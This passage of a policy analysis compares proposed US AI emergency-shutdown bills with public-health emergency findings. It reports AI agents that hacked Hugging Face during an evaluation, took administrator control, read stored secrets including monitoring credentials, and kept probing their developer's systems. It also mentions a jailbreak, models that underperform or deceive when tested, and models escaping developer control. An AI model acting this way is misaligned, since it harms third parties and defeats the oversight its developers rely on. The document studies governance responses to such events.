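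Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and a request not answered within five days would count as refused. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A company that fixed its model in the third month would have no right under the bill to ask for the order to end, though the department could presumably lift it. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

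The company would, however, reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, because it could challenge the order immediately.

The AI Kill Switch Act also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Fifteen days is a long time for an emergency power that can be used only after an incident has occurred. The department could investigate and issue subpoenas on its own, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

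The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, so Homeland Security could not use it to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department might argue that it was responding to a past incident, but it would usually shut down a model to prevent another. Congress would need to decide before an emergency which department was in charge, or the first order could lead to a lawsuit over who had the power to issue it.

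### Proposals to change who decides, and when

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think its emergency power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the bill's model of private auditing, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix weak safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

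Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would partly meet Fathom's request. It would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Such an order would presumably require a weaker finding than one of imminent catastrophe, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

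Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would make suspensions harder. It uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

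That would have an independent person review the finding before the order is issued, which neither July bill requires. It would also protect Anthropic's own business from a hasty official. The delay might be short if a judge could act within hours, but it could be dangerous if the government first had to explain a complicated model to a judge who had never seen one.

### Measures that require no emergency finding

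Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a review of AI models for advanced cyber capability, but the review is voluntary, so a developer could lawfully refuse it. The order also provides for an official designation, the closest thing in current federal policy to a finding about an AI model. A finding about capability is easier to check than a forecast of disaster, because officials can test whether a model can break into a computer system.

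S. 501, a Senate bill from 2025, would instead make HHS plan for health threats related to AI, without requiring any official to decide that a particular model was dangerous. HHS can already respond to an outbreak caused with an AI model's help, because Section 319 covers bioterrorist attacks whatever tools the attacker used.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. They then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

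The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Subramanyam had wanted the committee to work through the text in September, but in the middle of that month Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A December vote now looks very unlikely because Trahan is rewriting the bill.

Obernolte has not yet signed on to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, Lau and colleagues report. One dispute is over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may not need Obernolte's vote to pass the bill in the new Congress, but overriding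 a veto would be harder without it.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Moran may be better placed to promote it next year because he co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

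S. 501 seems to have made no more progress. The executive order needed no vote in Congress.

All three bills will lapse if they do not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, with new numbers, and start over in committee.

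## Which features of the health system suit a finding about a dangerous AI system?

A law on AI emergencies could take three features from the health system almost unchanged: a named official who decides, a separate finding for each consequence, and money that officials can spend before an emergency begins. It would need different rules on thresholds, advance findings, shared decisions and time limits. Giving AI developers the protection from lawsuits that the PREP Act gives drug companies would be a mistake.

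Few writers have compared AI with the health emergency statutes, and most who use a health analogy borrow from disease surveillance instead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that expert panels declare which of six phases a type of AI harm has reached. The phases run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to cases that are rare and under control.

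The researchers tried this on self-driving cars, using 75 incidents from about ten years of news reports. A raw count of incidents can mislead because it may rise when systems become more dangerous, when more people use them, or when journalists take more interest. The researchers concluded that statistical models could inform a panel's judgment but not replace it. Their proposed declarations would cover whole classes of harm, such as deepfake fraud, and would not restrict any particular AI model.

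China has a closer legal parallel. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four phases, and a national standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the O'Neill Institute's *Public Health Risks of Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as a possible threat to public health and describes a race to control it through law before it causes serious harm.

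### How does AI differ from a disease?

Most health findings permit or fund something, while a finding about an AI model would mostly stop a company and its customers from using the model.

On 12 June 2026, without any emergency finding, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

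The department was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and also worked on other models, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). After private negotiations, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and it published no standard for what had justified them.

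Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government and told the court that losing access was threatening its survival.

Health agencies have their own evidence because doctors and laboratories report cases to them, and their scientists can study a virus from any patient. But a frontier model's developer holds most of the evidence about it, including the test results, the records of what its agents did, and the model itself.

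Outsiders who investigate an AI incident therefore depend on the company. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Investigators can work honestly on those terms, but they cannot easily follow the evidence past the agreed dates.

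METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would be the closest equivalent to disease surveillance, but it would still rely on companies to notice that something had gone wrong.

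An AI emergency can also move faster than an outbreak, which usually gives officials days or weeks to respond. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. The event would have been over before an official could complete a normal consultation.

The remedy can also work faster for a dangerous AI system than for an epidemic, because a company can cut off a model on its own servers almost at once. No order can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so Maldonado argues that officials should evaluate such models before their developers publish them.

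Tests of a model are also harder to interpret than tests for a virus. A model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test, whereas a virus has the same genes in a laboratory as in a patient. If testers fail to find a dangerous capability, they may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may have underperformed. A successful demonstration is much better evidence, because a model is unlikely to complete a difficult cyberattack by luck.

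Even useful test results may not reach the government. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. The exception has a decent reason behind it, since developers might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every bad result. But the exception would leave officials without some of the earliest evidence of danger.

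### What could a finding have done about the Hugging Face breach?

If Congress had adapted the health findings to AI by July 2026, the facts known on each date of the Hugging Face breach would have supported different findings.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI first detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. No official could have made a finding about OpenAI's models during the attack, because the company did not know what was happening.

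Only a finding made in advance, like a material threat determination, could have helped at that stage. It might have named autonomous hacking as a hazard and funded better defenses. If Congress had attached duties to it, developers might also have had to isolate and monitor their hacking tests. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so there would have been some evidence for such a finding. Any duties would have had to cover internal use, because the main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to CyberScoop.

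On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not yet know which model the agents used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. These facts would have supported a finding of credible risk, because the same agents might attack someone else, but not an order to suspend a model, because nobody knew which one to suspend.

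A useful finding that day would have included a warning to other companies and an instruction to large developers to check their own records for signs of the attack. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 16 July, apparently without realizing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took another four days to make the connection. The agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's systems on 19 July, according to Axios. A duty to search might have shortened the delay, though OpenAI could have searched and missed the signs.

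On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the breach, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. An official could then have made a finding about particular models, and a provisional order of the kind in the FRONTIER Act would have suited the evidence. The order would have come a week too late to protect Hugging Face. Its main value would have been to make OpenAI's containment binding, so that the company could not restart the tests until someone outside it had checked the safeguards.

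The order need not have affected OpenAI's customers. The FRONTIER Act text would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model only for particular purposes, or only where specified safeguards are missing, so he could have stopped poorly isolated hacking tests without restricting other uses.

The detailed evidence came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of analysis. Until then, the public had mostly OpenAI's own account, though OpenAI (2026) said in late July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate it. The August reports could have supported a final finding, with written reasons and conditions for resuming the tests.

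The reports might have come too late for the FRONTIER Act's timetable. A provisional order served on 20 July could have lasted until 3 September at most, eight days after the reports appeared. But if OpenAI had asked for a hearing on 21 July, the Secretary would have had to decide by 20 August, before the independent analysis was public, so he would have needed his own investigators.

By late August the evidence also extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta had said their models had hacked real systems during testing, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A hazard finding about hacking tests in general would have been fairer than an order against OpenAI alone, and probably more useful.

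### Which features transfer?

The table gives a verdict on each feature of the health system.

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named decider | Transfers | One official can act quickly and has to answer for the decision afterwards. |
| Separate findings for separate consequences | Transfers | The facts may justify a warning or a test long before they justify a shutdown. |
| A credible-risk threshold | Transfers with changes | It suits warnings, testing and spending. An order against a company also needs evidence about the particular model. |
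| Hazard findings made in advance | Transfers with changes | Officials can name dangerous capabilities before an attack. AI changes much faster than anthrax does, so these findings need expiry dates. |
| Two keys for stronger powers | Transfers with changes | Two Cabinet members who serve the same President are a weak check. An independent technical body would be a better second key, if one official could still act alone for a few days. |
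| Short terms with renewal | Transfers with changes | A shutdown costs the company and its customers something every day, so each renewal should require new evidence of danger. |
| Liability protection | Fails | Drug companies may need encouragement to supply a product in an emergency. The developer of a dangerous model needs a reason to be careful. |
| Standing money | Transfers | Officials have to pay for tests before they can know whether a finding is justified. |

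Separate findings would let officials match the remedy to the evidence. Rasser proposes a scale that starts with a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, moves to restricted access, and ends with an emergency order for an acute threat to national security. The June dispute ended in restricted access, with Mythos 5 available to about 100 vetted US institutions. Maldonado takes this as proof that the government had narrower options than a worldwide shutdown, which seems right.

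Maldonado would also require the government to show, before it restricts a model, that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. This is worth checking, since a shutdown prevents little harm if users can switch to another model the next day. But it should not be an absolute requirement, because the alternative may be harder to misuse, and a developer should not be able to defend a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one.

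Hazard findings could use a list of events that must always be reported, as international health law does. Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox or certain other diseases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of control by the developer. Any of these would trigger an international response before anyone had proved harm.

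They justify early action when time to intervene is short, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may learn that its model gave someone weapons advice without learning what that person did next.

Gomez and her colleagues applied a wider set of criteria, which includes this list, to ten incidents. Under those criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. That result may be right for an international alarm, but a national government would surely want to know about the plot. Gomez and her colleagues also warn that a threshold cannot work if it requires data that nobody holds, which is a serious problem when developers have most of the evidence.

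A second key would require a trusted evaluator. Rasser argues that Congress has to create both the evaluator and the legal power to act on its results, because neither is much use without the other. His proposed agency could start a 72-hour review after a credible warning and then impose a temporary measure. Independent validation and a written decision would have to follow within 30 days.

Skeptics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours when developers test their own for months. Rasser replies that the agency would only check one specific claim, using results it already had from a pre-release review. That answer is reasonable for commercial products, but this approach would not have worked in July, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that mainly drove the attack and so would have had no reason to submit it for review.

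The agency would also need to be independent in practice. The obvious starting point is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. But the Commerce Secretary, who would also issue orders under the FRONTIER Act, can dismiss the Center's leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its funding.

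A general liability shield for developers would be a mistake, but a narrower one could help the government learn about dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal from the Biden years, suggested shielding companies from certain kinds of regulatory liability when they report dangerous capabilities. A 2015 law gives similar protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Companies will be more willing to report dangers if doing so does not lead directly to a penalty, but they should still be liable for the harm their models cause.

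The cost of being prepared looks modest. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an office to receive and sort 100 to 1,000 reports a year would initially need about $8 million a year. Testing costs more. Rasser reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year. That annual budget is less than a sixth of what the CDC's reserve fund for infectious diseases held in June 2026.

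### Would emergency powers over AI become routine?

The Cato Institute warned in October 2026 that fear of AI could lead officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency had occurred. It was mainly concerned with governors. Many state disaster laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take private property. A governor might therefore use these existing laws against an AI company.

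Cato proposed several limits:

- A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, which might come from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
- Each declaration would have a fixed term, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.
- The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

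Cato cites a model state health law that tells governors to consult the public health authority before they declare an emergency. This is apparently the model act that the American Bar Association article describes, which scholars at Johns Hopkins and Georgetown wrote after the attacks of 2001. Cato also notes that during COVID-19, Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Ohio and other states limited their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them.

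The list of permitted tools and the demand for new evidence at each renewal are easy to accept. The independent finding is harder to combine with speed. Cato maintains that its limits would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis, but an independent analysis can take weeks. METR and Redwood published theirs 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The independent finding would therefore have to be a condition for keeping an order in force, and a short provisional order would have to be available until the finding is made.

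Requiring a legislative vote within 14 days makes sense for a general declaration that gives a governor many powers, but less sense for an order against one AI model. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so an order could lapse because the legislature was not in session. A court is also better suited than a legislature to weigh evidence about a single company's product.

In December, after Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency, the Cato Institute warned of a "boy who cried wolf" moment, in which false alarms could lead people to take a real AI emergency less seriously. It accepted that a real one could happen, for example through a widespread cyberattack.

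Sanders's speech was not a formal finding, so it is weak evidence about them. But the concern is fair, and the June shutdown gives it some support. The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the jailbreak, and the public had no written evidence to judge them by. Maldonado adds that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if the government responds by shutting the models down. A false alarm could therefore leave the government with less of the information it needs to recognize a real danger.

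Separate findings would reduce this problem, because an official who announces a credible risk has not claimed that a disaster is happening and can withdraw the finding if further tests are reassuring. It would also help if the official published the evidence for and against the finding, as Secretary Kennedy did for Andes virus.

The CyberScoop commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s plan for encryption devices that the government could unlock. The risk to safety controls is real, since OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. But a company that hosts a model can already turn it off, so the risk is mainly a reason to protect the switch well.

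Supporters of advance authority answer that officials will act in a crisis whether or not Congress has prepared for one. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June shutdown showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Officials who fail to prepare may have to choose between a crackdown and accepting a dangerous model, according to an article in Lawfare. Representative Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

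The two sides are closer than they sound, because Cato also wants legislatures to write the rules before a crisis. The June shutdown is good evidence for doing so. The lack of a law designed for AI did not protect Anthropic or its customers, and it left them without advance notice, written evidence or a clear way to appeal.

A new law could still make shutdowns more common. Legion argued in its lawsuit that no existing statute authorized the June order, and fear of losing such a case may discourage officials from issuing another. A clear statute would remove that fear. Congress could partly offset this effect by barring officials from using the older laws, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks.
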